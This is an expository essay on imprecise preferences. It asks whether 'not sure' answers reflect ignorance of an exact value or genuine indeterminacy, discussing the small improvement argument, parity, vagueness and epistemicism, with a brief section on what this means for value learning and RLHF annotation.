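# Imprecise preferences: ignorance of a true value or genuine indeterminacy

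## What an imprecise preference is and the two ways to read it

Preference imprecision is a person's inability to say, over some range of comparisons, which of two options they prefer. Economists have measured it since the 1980s by letting people answer "I'm not sure" when they compare a gamble with a sum of money. Philosophers have long debated a related problem, how to compare things as different as two careers. The term does not specify why people cannot say which option they prefer. They may have an exact preference that they cannot identify, or they may have no exact preference. This question belongs to decision theory and the philosophy of value, and it has recently become a practical one because engineers now build AI systems that learn what people want from their choices.

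### One lottery and one range of doubt

A lottery pays £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise. How much is it worth to you? Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, put questions of this kind to people with a table that set the lottery against sums of money, rising from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each sum the person marked one of three answers: sure they prefer the lottery, sure they prefer the money, or not sure. To explain the table, the economists filled it in for an imaginary respondent:

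| Sum of money | Answer | Choice, if the respondent has to make one |
|---|---|---|
| £17 to £23 | Sure: the lottery | Lottery |
| £23.50 and £24 | Not sure | Lottery |
| £24.50 to £26.50 | Not sure | Money |
| £27 to £35 | Sure: the money | Money |

The range from £23.50 to £26.50 is this respondent's imprecision interval. The right-hand column comes from a further step, in which the experimenters asked everyone to draw a line where they would switch from the lottery to the money. They needed a choice even in the doubtful rows because they paid each person by drawing one table and one row at random and giving them what they had chosen there. The imaginary respondent draws the line just after £24, and Cubitt and colleagues record £24 as the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum worth exactly as much to the person as the lottery.

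Now take the row for £25, where the respondent is unsure but takes the money if they have to choose.

On the ignorance reading, the respondent values the lottery at an exact sum but does not know what it is. If the sum is £25.80, they prefer the lottery to £25 and make a small mistake by taking the money. If it is £24.20, they choose correctly without knowing it. Either way, there is a right answer about which they prefer, and they might find it through better introspection.

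On the indeterminacy reading, no exact sum is the lottery's true value to the respondent. The respondent has no true exact preference between the lottery and £25, so taking the money is neither a mistake nor a success. They have just picked, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins, and £24 is where their picks switched from the lottery to the money. People who hold this view disagree about what replaces an exact preference. Some say the comparison is vague, and others say the options are on a par, roughly equal or incomparable.

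Cubitt and colleagues call the switch point the person's own best estimate of their certainty equivalent. That wording suggests the ignorance reading, since an estimate has to be an estimate of something. Their discussion, however, leaves the matter open. "Not sure" might express a person's awareness that they would choose differently on another occasion. Or it might express a lack of confidence in their reasons, as when a man who only loosely follows French politics is asked in December 2014 whether François Hollande is President of France. This comparison may fail, because there was a fact about who was President, whatever the man could remember, and the two readings differ on whether there is a corresponding fact for the respondent to be unsure about at £25.

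### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is a subjective comparative evaluation: it belongs to someone, and it ranks one thing against another. Logicians usually start from a single relation, "at least as good as" in the person's own evaluation, and define the rest from it:

- A person *prefers* X to Y if they rank X at least as good as Y but do not rank Y at least as good as X.
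- They are *exactly indifferent* if they rank each at least as good as the other.
- They have a *preference gap* if they rank neither at least as good as the other.

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options X and Y, the person ranks X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both.

A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the person may shrug. What separates them is the effect of another 50p. If the respondent were exactly indifferent between the lottery and £25, then, as someone who likes more money and whose preferences are consistent, they would prefer £25.50 to the lottery. But they are unsure about £25.50 as well. The imprecision interval has seven rows, and exact indifference can hold in one of them at most. Some researchers have therefore offered the two answers separately. Cubitt and colleagues describe an experiment of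 1987 in which Cohen, Jaffray and Said let people report either definite indifference or uncertainty. (They then merged the two ranges and took the midpoint as the person's valuation.)

The ignorance reading is compatible with completeness, because the respondent's preferences do rank the lottery against £25 even though the respondent doesn't know the ranking. A preference gap is a failure of completeness by definition. Vagueness is harder to classify, since each way of making a vague comparison exact would produce a complete ranking. Economists commonly assume completeness, though sometimes with reservations. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) cites Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory. People can also make everyday choices without complete preferences. Someone who knows which of five objects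 they like best can choose it without ranking the other four.

Both readings of "unsure" assume that a preference is a state of mind, because each allows a person to choose the money without preferring it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead. On that definition, the respondent who takes the £25 prefers it, and that preference is neither unknown nor indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not gone as far as Samuelson.

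### Missing facts, hidden preferences and no preference

People are often unsure because they do not know enough about the options. Someone choosing between two flats, one of them unseen, may have exact preferences about light, noise and rent, and lack only the facts. The lottery case removes most of this ignorance. Respondents knew that the bag held 100 numbered balls and that any number up to 60 won £35, while the rest won £17. The average payout is 0.6 × £35 + 0.4 × £17 = £27.80. A respondent can work this out and still be unsure whether they prefer the lottery to £25, because the average does not settle how much the risk of ending up with £17 should count. They may also not know how disappointed they would feel on drawing ball 61, but a person could predict that accurately and still not know how to weigh it against the chance of an extra £10.

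If someone still cannot rank two options once the facts are in, either they have a preference that they cannot see or they have no preference at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how they could be completed. Some are *uniquely resolvable*, meaning that the person already has a complete ranking, which observation or introspection could reveal. This is the ignorance reading. Others are *multiply resolvable*, meaning that the person could complete the ranking in several ways and nothing yet determines which. Still others are *irresolvable*, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The indeterminacy reading covers the last two kinds.

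A uniquely resolvable gap and a multiply resolvable one can look the same in practice. Suppose the respondent thinks for ten minutes and settles on £25.20. If they could just as well have settled on £24.60, they made the value rather than found it. But nobody can check this, because the same ten minutes of thought can't be repeated to see whether they would lead to a different answer.

The economist Amartya Sen drew an earlier and better-known distinction between *tentative* and *assertive* incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when someone has not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more thought or information. It is assertive when they maintain that the pair cannot be ranked. This distinction is similar to the one between the two readings, but they don't match exactly. Tentative incompleteness covers both the person with the unseen flat, who lacks facts, and the person who will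 form a new preference after ten minutes of thought. Someone who asserts incompleteness can also be wrong, since they may sincerely insist that they cannot rank two things while a hidden value determines their choices.

### Levi on imprecision and indeterminacy

The philosopher Isaac Levi came closer to this contrast, though he was writing about probability. Some theorists represent a person's degrees of belief by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, objected that they conflated two ideas. On a "black box" construal, exactly one function in the set is the person's real state of belief, and the set lists the hypotheses about which one it is. On a "permissibility" construal, the state of belief itself admits several functions, and the person may rationally use any of them in deciding what to do. Levi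 calls the first case "imprecision", a narrower use than economists' "preference imprecision", and the second "indeterminacy". Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, again distinguished a numerically exact judgment that the person can represent only imprecisely from a judgment that is itself indeterminate.

The difference affects what counts as a mistake. Levi uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The first choice is between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning it if the ball is black. The second, separate choice is between winning $100 on red-or-yellow and winning it on black-or-yellow. Red is the better bet in the first choice only if the probability of black, *b*, is below 1/3. In the second, black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3 and red-or-yellow with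 probability 1 − *b*, so black-or-yellow is better only if *b* is above 1/3. No single value of *b* supports choosing both red and black-or-yellow.

Levi's "strict Bayesian" holds that a rational person is committed to one value of *b*, whether they know it or not, and so must regard that pair of choices as an error. Levi does not regard it as an error, because if every value of *b* from 0 to 2/3 is permissible, each choice is best under some permissible value, and a person need not use the same value for two separate problems. He makes a parallel point about utilities, the numbers that represent how much a person values outcomes.

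Suppose the respondent keeps the lottery on Monday when someone offers £25 for it, then gives up an identical lottery for £24.50 on Tuesday. The first choice implies a hidden value of at least £25 and the second a value of at most £24.50, so no fixed value fits both. On the ignorance reading, either the value changed overnight or one of the choices went against the respondent's own preference. On the indeterminacy reading, neither choice need have gone against the respondent's preference.

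Levi notes that a person may decline to give an exact probability after a "very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant one, so indeterminacy need not come from confusion. He also points out that ignorance and indeterminacy can occur together, since someone whose state of belief admits many probability functions may not know which ones. Similarly, the respondent's £23.50 and £26.50 could be poor guesses at the limits of a genuinely indeterminate range.

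### What a person prefers and what is better

Philosophers mostly debate which of two things is better, while economists mostly debate what people prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. It surveys rival accounts of the apparent cases: one thing is better but we do not know which, "better" is vague, or there is a further relation beyond better, worse and equal. These accounts resemble the readings of "unsure" set out above, and the two debates share some arguments. But the debates have separate histories, and a conclusion in one does not automatically apply to the other.

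A person can have an exact preference between two things even when neither is better. In *Value Relations*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2008) followed a suggestion of Joshua Gert's and treated claims about value as claims about which preferences are rational. X is better than Y if rationality requires preferring X. The two are on a par if rationality permits preferring X and also permits preferring Y. On this account, many things could be on a par even if everyone had complete preferences about them. Conversely, someone who has never thought about pensions may have no preference between two funds even though one is plainly better.

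The difference matters most for the ignorance reading. Which of two careers is better might depend on unknown facts about the careers themselves or about how the next thirty years turn out. But a hidden preference has to depend on something about the person, such as their dispositions or what they would conclude on reflection. So an argument that we don't know what is better gives no reason, by itself, to think that the respondent has an exact value for the lottery. The two debates coincide only for someone who holds that what is better for a person is what better satisfies their preferences. Some philosophers hold refined versions of that view.

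### Why a value learner needs to know

A value learner is a system that estimates what a person wants or values from their choices, ratings or answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a standard model of one, the assistance game. In this model, a human and a robot share a single utility function that only the human knows, and the robot has to learn it from what the human does. Both readings of "unsure" are a problem for this model. On the ignorance reading, the human does not fully know the function either, and on the indeterminacy reading, there may be no single function to know.

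Training chatbots on human feedback relies on the same assumption. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this procedure assumes each annotator has a preference to report, and argues that some answers come from people who have none. Annotators often have no way to say so. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle and no "not sure". An annotator who is exactly indifferent, one who has a preference but doesn't know what it is, and one who has a gap must all tick the middle box or guess.

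When ten of that study's participants repeated their judgments three days later, they favoured the same response in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better", but in only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers tested their models on the "much better" answers alone, which sensibly gives a cleaner test but leaves open whether the excluded answers reflected faint preferences or none. Benavoli and colleagues show that people who have to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different days, and that a learning algorithm built to read every choice as a preference, however faint, will treat this inconsistency as irrationality.

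A learner might watch the lottery respondent switch at £24 one day and £25.50 the next, and report the average, £24.75. More days of data would make the average steadier under either reading. If there is a hidden value, and the respondent's errors are not biased in one direction, the average approaches that value. If there is none, the learner gets a precise measurement of how the respondent chooses, and may treat it as what the respondent wants.

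## What the small improvement argument rules out and what it leaves open

More days of choices would not reveal whether the lottery respondent has a hidden value. The small improvement argument, the best-known argument that some comparisons have no exact answer, needs no further data. It relies on the observation that slightly improving one option often doesn't make a hard choice any easier.

### The argument about betterness

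The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the lawyer's career would make it better. But a slightly improved career as a lawyer still doesn't seem better than the one as a clarinettist, so the two are not equally good either.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gave the argument its name and a general form. Let V be the standard of comparison, such as goodness as a career, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A:

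1. Judged by V, neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. Judged by V, A+ is better than A.
3. Yet A+ is still no better than B, judged by V.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, and none of the three standard relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

Chang's own example compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, then improves the legal career by $1,000. The argument requires V to stay the same throughout. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the extra money might make the job better only *as a legal career*, which would change V partway through. Chang answers by comparing two legal careers, in public interest law and corporate law, so that V can remain goodness as a legal career.

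Rabinowicz (2009) recounts in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that Raz called this kind of one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability". Raz did not think that every incommensurable pair has this mark. Two options might be incommensurable, with neither better and the two not equal, even though any improvement to one would make it better than the other.

### Where the argument came from

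The argument was first about preferences and only later about values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce presented a version he attributed to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers mostly trace it to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 imagined a woman weighing her virtue against money. In a passage quoted in Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, she seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and between her virtue and $1,500, but would rather have $1,500 than $1,000. De Sousa preferred to say that the options were incomparable.

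In 1984 Derek Parfit applied the argument to a novelist and a poet competing for a literary prize, neither of whom is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first but need not be better than the novelist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the argument for conflicting moral requirements in 1985, and Raz's version appeared at about the same time. Not all of them drew de Sousa's conclusion. Parfit thought that the poet and the novelist were roughly equal, and Chang later used the argument as the first step in a case for parity.

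### The lottery and the role of transitivity

For the lottery respondent, another 50p is the small improvement, and the argument starts from three observations. They prefer neither the lottery nor £25 to the other. They prefer £25.50 to £25. Yet they do not prefer £25.50 to the lottery. It follows that they are not exactly indifferent between the lottery and £25, so they have a preference gap. (On Samuelson's definition of preference as choice, the argument cannot begin.)

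The conclusion depends on transitivity, the principle that someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Suppose the respondent were exactly indifferent between £25 and the lottery. They would then rank £25 at least as high as the lottery, and since they prefer £25.50 to £25, by transitivity they would also rank £25.50 at least as high as the lottery. They could not also rank the lottery at least as high as £25.50, because they would then have to rank £25 at least as high as £25.50, and they prefer £25.50. So they would have to prefer £25.50 to the lottery, which contradicts the third observation.

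Some versions of the argument seem to do without transitivity. In 2016, Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter wrote "x = y" for "x and y are equally good" and then substituted x and y for each other, as logicians do with two names for the same thing. But Raleigh points out that equally good things are still different things. Assuming that one can always replace the other in further comparisons already assumes the part of transitivity that the argument needs.

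Raleigh's main criticism is that the argument works just as well in reverse. If preferences are complete, a respondent who prefers neither the lottery nor £25 must be exactly indifferent between them. But they prefer £25.50 to £25 and still do not prefer £25.50 to the lottery, so their preferences are not transitive. The three observations are inconsistent with completeness and transitivity together, but they give no reason to drop one rather than the other. Defenders of transitivity often appeal to money pumps, schemes in which someone with cyclical preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up where they started. Raleigh replies that money-pump arguments assume completeness, so they can't help us choose between the two principles, but still leans weakly towards keeping transitivity.

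The reversal supports the ignorance reading less than it might seem to. If the respondent had complete but intransitive preferences, and really preferred neither option in any of the seven doubtful rows, they would be indifferent between the lottery and £25, between the lottery and £25.50, and so on. No single sum would be the lottery's exact value, so anyone who believes in a hidden value has to challenge the observations.

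### Not preferring and not knowing

Donald Regan, replying to Raz in 1989, and Christopher Gowans, replying to Sinnott-Armstrong in 1994, questioned how anyone can be sure that neither option is better. The merits of two careers or two artists can differ so much that a careful judge may be entitled to claim only uncertainty about how they compare. Chang called this objection "simple but powerful" and knew of no defender of incomparability who had adequately answered it.

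The argument requires that the respondent *does not prefer* £25.50 to the lottery. But someone who ticks "not sure" has said only that they *do not know whether* they prefer it. Suppose the lottery has a definite value to them, but they don't know what it is. The table shows whether the two observations in doubt hold for each of four possible values. In every row the respondent prefers £25.50 to £25, and they cannot tell which row describes them.

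| Hidden value of the lottery | "Prefers neither the lottery nor £25" | "Does not prefer £25.50 to the lottery" |
|---|---|---|
| £24.20 | False: prefers £25 | False: prefers £25.50 |
| £25.00 | True: exactly indifferent | False: prefers £25.50 |
| £25.20 | False: prefers the lottery | False: prefers £25.50 |
| £25.80 | False: prefers the lottery | True: prefers the lottery |

Any hidden value makes at least one of these observations false. Unless the value is exactly £25, the respondent has a preference between the lottery and £25. If it is exactly £25, they prefer £25.50 to the lottery. If we weakened the observations to claims about what the respondent knows, they would all be true, but the conclusion would no longer follow, because the respondent could be exactly indifferent at £25 without knowing it.

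This shows only that the argument can't persuade someone who already believes in a hidden value, not that such a value exists. Some philosophers do believe in one. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, defends the view that hard choices are hard because we don't know which option is better, even though the options are fully comparable.

### When the comparison is vague

The argument can also fail without anyone being ignorant of anything. If "prefers" is vague, it may be neither true nor false that the respondent prefers £25.50 to the lottery, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Rabinowicz treats this as a separate objection and sets out three claims about betterness that are consistent with each other. Applied to the lottery, they are:

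- It is indeterminate whether the respondent is indifferent between the lottery and £25.
- It is determinate that they prefer £25.50 to £25.
- It is indeterminate whether they prefer £25.50 to the lottery.

These claims are also consistent with complete preferences, as long as every way of making the comparison exact yields a complete ranking. The small improvement argument works only if it is *false* that the respondent prefers £25.50. If it is neither true nor false, indifference at £25 remains one of the admissible answers.

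In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objected that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague comparatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wasserman (2004) and Gustafsson (2013) among those who argue that one of the three standard relations might hold even if it is indeterminate which one. In a later chapter, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that the argument by itself is consistent with vagueness.

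Chang nevertheless denies that hard cases are vague cases, partly because of how they strike us. When we compare two very different careers, it seems definite that neither is better, whereas it may seem unclear whether a balding man is bald. Chang reports Wasserman's suggestion that vagueness might feel different with "better", which relates two things, than with "bald", which describes one, but Chang sees no such difference. Chang's description may fit careers, but it doesn't fit the lottery respondent, who says that they are not sure. Someone facing a borderline case might well give that answer, but so could someone who doesn't know the true value.

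### Coffee, tea and first-person authority

Chang's answer to the epistemic objection begins with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of warm, fragrant jasmine tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the original, but you judge that it would not taste better than the coffee. Chang argues that you know everything relevant and have first-person authority, meaning that your own judgment settles which cup tastes better to you. A sceptic would have to say that you cannot, even in principle, know which drink tastes better to you.

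Chang allows that a person can sometimes be wrong about this. For example, an extra grain of sugar makes a drink sweeter even if nobody can taste the difference. But Chang replies that coffee and tea differ in ways that anyone can taste. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the first drink may be fading by the time you try the second. Chang avoids this problem by replacing the drinks with a blue dress and a red dress that you can see side by side.

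But you can easily tell coffee from tea and still fail to notice that you like one of them slightly more. Suppose you like the jasmine to degree 10, the coffee to degree 11 and the improved jasmine to degree 12, and you notice a difference in how much you like two drinks only when it is at least 2. You would notice that you like the improved jasmine more than the original, but not that you like the coffee more or less than either tea. Your judgments would match those in Chang's example even though you had a complete ranking.

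With that threshold, however, three jasmine teas, each noticeably better than the last, could not all seem level with the coffee. The lottery respondent is unsure about seven sums, each recognisably better than the one before. To explain this, a believer in hidden values would have to make the further, plausible assumption that people find it harder to compare a lottery with money than to compare two sums of money.

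Behaviour might also count against your judgment. Suppose you say that neither cup is better, yet on nine mornings out of ten, with both cups within reach, you take the coffee. Unless habit or something else explains this, it is reasonable to think that you like the coffee slightly more than you realise. So Chang's reply is decisive only if a drink's tasting better to you *consists in* your judging that it does. If your judgment is a report of how much you enjoy each cup, it is good evidence against a large hidden preference but weak evidence against a small one.

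### Careers, artists and lotteries

The reply is much weaker for careers and artists. With coffee and tea, only your own response could make your judgment false. But which career is better for you may depend on facts you don't have and on how much weight you ought to give to money, and whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo doesn't depend on you. Chang recognises that a sceptic could concede the coffee and tea case and still insist that every interesting case is one of ignorance. She adds that one genuine case would show that sometimes none of the three standard relations holds.

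For cases without first-person authority, Chang describes a committee choosing between two philosophers, Aye and Bea, based on the talent shown in their writings so far. The members have examined all the work, gathered opinions from around the world and argued at length, and they conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. Chang says the members are not uncertain, because they have positive evidence that neither is better. Anyone who thinks the members are wrong has to explain why careful people so regularly make the same mistake.

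One possible explanation is that people who search carefully for a difference and find none conclude that there is none. Chang considers a similar explanation and rejects it, arguing that the committee has more to go on than a lack of evidence. But the committee's work mainly supports the claim that neither candidate is *much* better. It is hard to see what the committee could have read that would count against Bea being slightly better.

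A preference about a lottery resembles a taste in that it belongs to the respondent and no independent fact about merit could make it wrong. But the respondent can't sample the options as a coffee drinker can. They have to weigh the risk of the smaller prize against the chance of the larger one, and they may do this badly. There is also a simpler problem with extending Chang's reply to them. First-person authority covers only the judgments people actually make. The coffee drinker judges that neither cup is better, but the respondent ticks "not sure", and their authority over that answer establishes only that they are unsure. To get the evidence Chang's reply needs, an experimenter would have to offer another box, such as "I prefer neither, and I still would if you added 50p".

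Chang also has a version of the argument that does not rely on judgments about particular pairs. It seems that one more dollar of salary could never turn a worse career into a better one. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the philosophical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. If no single dollar takes it from worse to better, then at some salary it must be neither worse nor better. It cannot be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

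The same reasoning would apply to sums between £17 and £35, but a believer in hidden values will reject its premise. If the lottery is worth £25.20 to the respondent, then raising the sum from £25 to £25.50 does switch their preference from the lottery to the money. Chang also acknowledges that her reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle in which one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not, so a man with a full head of hair counts as bald. She argues separately that it does not share the puzzle's flaw.

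### What survives the objections

The respondent's uncertainty still rules out their knowing that they are exactly indifferent between the lottery and £25, provided their preferences are transitive and they have thought the matter through. They know that they prefer £25.50 to £25. If they also knew that they were exactly indifferent between the lottery and £25, they could easily infer that they prefer £25.50 to the lottery, but they are unsure whether they do.

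Adding 50p does not rule out known indifference at £26.50, the top of the imprecision interval, because the respondent is sure that they prefer £27 to the lottery. Subtracting 50p does rule it out. If they knew that they were indifferent at £26.50, they would know that they preferred the lottery to £26, but they are unsure about £26 too. The respondent therefore does not know that they are indifferent at any of the seven sums, and an experimenter who records "not sure" as "indifferent" misreports the answer. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) shows that the small improvement argument is one of three such arguments and derives the exact rationality conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. It adds that these arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

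The respondent may still have a hidden value, which could even be exactly £25. The comparison may also be vague. If the three observations are true as they stand, and preferences are transitive, the respondent has a gap. The matching conclusion about the two careers is that neither is better and they are not equally good. Concluding that they are incomparable also requires what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good. Chang rejects it because she thinks two careers can be comparable by being on a par.

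## The ignorance reading: an exact preference the person cannot see

Suppose the lottery is worth exactly £24.37 to the respondent, so they prefer £24.38 to it. Anyone who believes in such a figure has to explain what makes it £24.37, and why a person who has thought hard and answers honestly is unsure about every amount from £23.50 to £26.50. The respondent might lack facts about the lottery, or might get a slightly different answer each time they consult their preference. Or it might be impossible for anyone to know the exact point at which "prefers" starts to apply.

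### Missing facts about the options

An option's value to someone depends partly on facts about it, so a person who lacks those facts, like the one with the unseen flat, can fail to know that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a general version of this view to Forrester (2022). On this view, options that seem incommensurable may really be comparable, but the knowledge needed to rank them may be hard or even impossible to get.

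However, people can sometimes know what they prefer even when they lack relevant facts. Suppose someone is choosing between a flat they have seen, which is worth £980 a month to them, and one they haven't. They would value the unseen flat at £1,100 if it is sunny and £900 if it is dark. They think the two are equally likely and don't mind the risk, so the unseen flat is worth £1,000 to them on average, and they prefer it given what they know now. But there is a 50% chance that they would prefer the flat they have already seen after viewing the other one. If they say "I'm not sure which I prefer", they may mean only that they don't know which they would prefer after the viewing.

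The lottery respondents had such facts. They might have lacked practice at valuing lotteries, but Cubitt and colleagues found that imprecision did not tend to change systematically with experience, so if the respondents were missing anything, it was a fact about themselves.

### Noise around a settled preference

Economists often model choice by assuming that each option has a settled utility for the person and that a random error affects every choice. The person takes the money if

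*U*(money) − *U*(lottery) + *e* > 0,

where *e* is the error, which averages zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure utility in pounds, set the value of the lottery at £24.37, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1. The person's chances of taking the money are then:

| Sum of money | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|
| £23 | 9% |
| £24 | 36% |
| £24.50 | 55% |
| £25 | 74% |
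| £26 | 95% |

Someone who realised they had at least a 5% chance of choosing the other way might sensibly tick "not sure". With these numbers, they would tick it in the seven rows from £23 to £26, the same number as the imaginary respondent. Their settled utilities fix the value, but they can't identify it because each attempt to consult those utilities gives a slightly different result.

Averaging many independent choices would remove this kind of ignorance, but this can be slow. If the person drew one switch point a day, the average would typically be within half a penny of the true value only after about 110 years, and few people's preferences stay fixed for that long.

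Averaging fails altogether if the errors lean in one direction. *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* recommends that economists borrow from psychophysics, the study of how people's reports of what they perceive relate to measurable features of their surroundings. The economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford built a model of this kind. In it, a person chooses between a sure sum *C* and a gamble that pays *X* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. They want as much money as possible on average, so they should take the gamble whenever *pX* is greater than *C*. But they have only noisy impressions of the two sums:

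1. The impression of each sum is its logarithm plus a random error. Because of the logarithm, £10 and £11 are as hard to tell apart as £100 and £110.
2. The person corrects each impression using their experience of how large such sums usually are, which pulls their estimate towards the typical size. They give the impression a weight β, which is 1 if there is no noise and gets smaller as the noise grows.
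3. They take the gamble if *p* times their estimate of *X* is greater than their estimate of *C*.

The person is then equally likely to choose either option when *X*/*C* = (1/*p*)^(1/β). Take a 60% chance of £35 and otherwise nothing, which pays £21 on average. Without noise, the person switches to the sure sum at £21. If β is 0.8, they switch at about £18.48. They look as if they dislike risk, although they only want the highest average payout.

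An observer who averaged thousands of this person's choices would get a very steady £18.48. Whether that is the hidden value depends on what counts as the person's preference. If the preference is the aim that guides their choices, the hidden value is £21, and noise hides it from both the person and the observer. The same question arises for the lottery respondent, who switches at £24 although their lottery pays £27.80 on average. The £3.80 difference may show how much they dislike risk, which would be part of their preference. Some of it may also come from misjudging the sums, and the observer may not be able to tell how much from choices alone.

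Noisy choices don't show that a person has a settled preference. Someone whose preference drifts from one moment to the next, or who picks without preferring either option, could choose with exactly the chances in the table. Cubitt and colleagues found that imprecision is related to variability in choice, but we would expect that on all three accounts. Bayrak and Hey (2020), in *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, note that "preference imprecision" seems to mean different things to different people, and they list both "randomness" and "incompleteness" as related terms. Modelling every choice as a settled utility plus an error assumes the ignorance reading.

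### Boundaries that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the theory that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. According to its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. People's use of the word "bald" fixes that number, but usage is too complicated for anyone to work it out.

Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. You don't know something if you could very easily have been wrong about it. Suppose the boundary is at 4,000 hairs and someone correctly guesses 4,000. If speakers had used "bald" very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 3,990, and the same person would still have guessed 4,000. They were right by luck, so they didn't know where the boundary was. Counting hairs would not help, because they were never unsure how many hairs anyone had.

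Williamson (2000) also applied the idea to people's knowledge of their own minds. He calls a state "luminous" if anyone who is in it can always know that they are, and argues that hardly any states are luminous. The argument can be adapted to the lottery by raising the sum of money from £17 one penny at a time. Start with two assumptions:

- Whenever the respondent prefers the lottery to a sum, they know that they do.
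- Whenever they know that they prefer the lottery to a sum, they also prefer it to a sum one penny larger.

The second assumption is the margin for error. The respondent is almost equally confident about two sums a penny apart, so if their confidence is misplaced at the larger sum, it isn't reliable enough to count as knowledge at the smaller one. At £17 they prefer the lottery and know it. The second assumption then implies that they prefer it to £17.01, and the first implies that they know this too. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that they prefer the lottery to £35. But £35 is the lottery's top prize, and nobody would rather have the lottery than get that sum for certain. If we keep the second assumption, we have to give up the first, so at some sum the respondent prefers the lottery without knowing it.

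Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, use Williamson's result to explain why almost everyone believes in preference gaps. People look for a preference, find none, and conclude they have none, because they assume they would know if they had one. Dorr and colleagues call it a familiar idea that people can find it very hard to know which of two options they prefer.

This explanation makes gaps less obvious but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the respondent prefers the lottery up to £23.90, has a gap until £26.10, and prefers the money from then on. The penny-by-penny argument also applies to them, since they wouldn't know exactly where their preference for the lottery ended. A one-penny margin also explains very little ignorance. To explain seven doubtful rows, the margin has to be well over a pound on each side, and the most likely reason for such a wide margin is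 noise in the respondent's access to their own preference.

### One exact point of equality or a sharply bounded gap

In 2018 the philosophers Edmund Flanigan and John Halstead applied epistemicism to the small improvement argument. They concluded that if epistemicism is true and the hard cases in the argument are borderline cases of vague comparisons, then the options in those cases are comparable after all. They did not try to establish either condition.

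Flanigan and Halstead compare a painter, Francis, with a musician, Kate, and then suppose a small improvement to one of Francis's frescoes. They argue that if epistemicism is true, exactly one of three claims is true, though nobody can know which: Francis is more creative, Kate is more creative, or they are equally creative. On this view, people who conclude that none is true have mistaken their ignorance of the ranking for the absence of a ranking.

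Epistemicism doesn't by itself imply that the lottery respondent has a hidden value, because the unknown facts could take two forms. In the first, as Francis's work gets better, he remains less creative than Kate up to an exact point, equals her there, and is more creative from then on. In the second, which John Broome had pointed out, Francis and Kate are incomparable within a zone whose edges are exact but unknowable. For the respondent, the first form means a hidden value, such as £24.37, while the second means a preference gap that might run from exactly £23.81 to exactly £26.12.

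One of Flanigan and Halstead's two arguments for the first version concerns equality. The zone can't contain a point at which Francis and Kate are equally creative, because then any improvement to Francis would put him ahead of her and any decline would put him behind, so they would never be incomparable. If there is a zone, then, they are never exactly equal. But Flanigan and Halstead think that a well-informed judge could remain unsure whether they are. This seems weak evidence. The small improvement argument has persuaded many people that Francis and Kate are not equal, and those who are still unsure could be failing to see this.

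The other argument is more troublesome for defenders of the zone. Epistemicism implies that there is an exact point at which someone starts to count as creative. Suppose Elton is just above that point and Freddie just below it. Someone who is creative is more creative than someone who is not, so Elton is more creative than Freddie, even though they are creative in such different ways that we would never be able to tell. The two are therefore comparable, although they were meant to fall in a zone of incomparability, and the same could be true of any number of other pairs.

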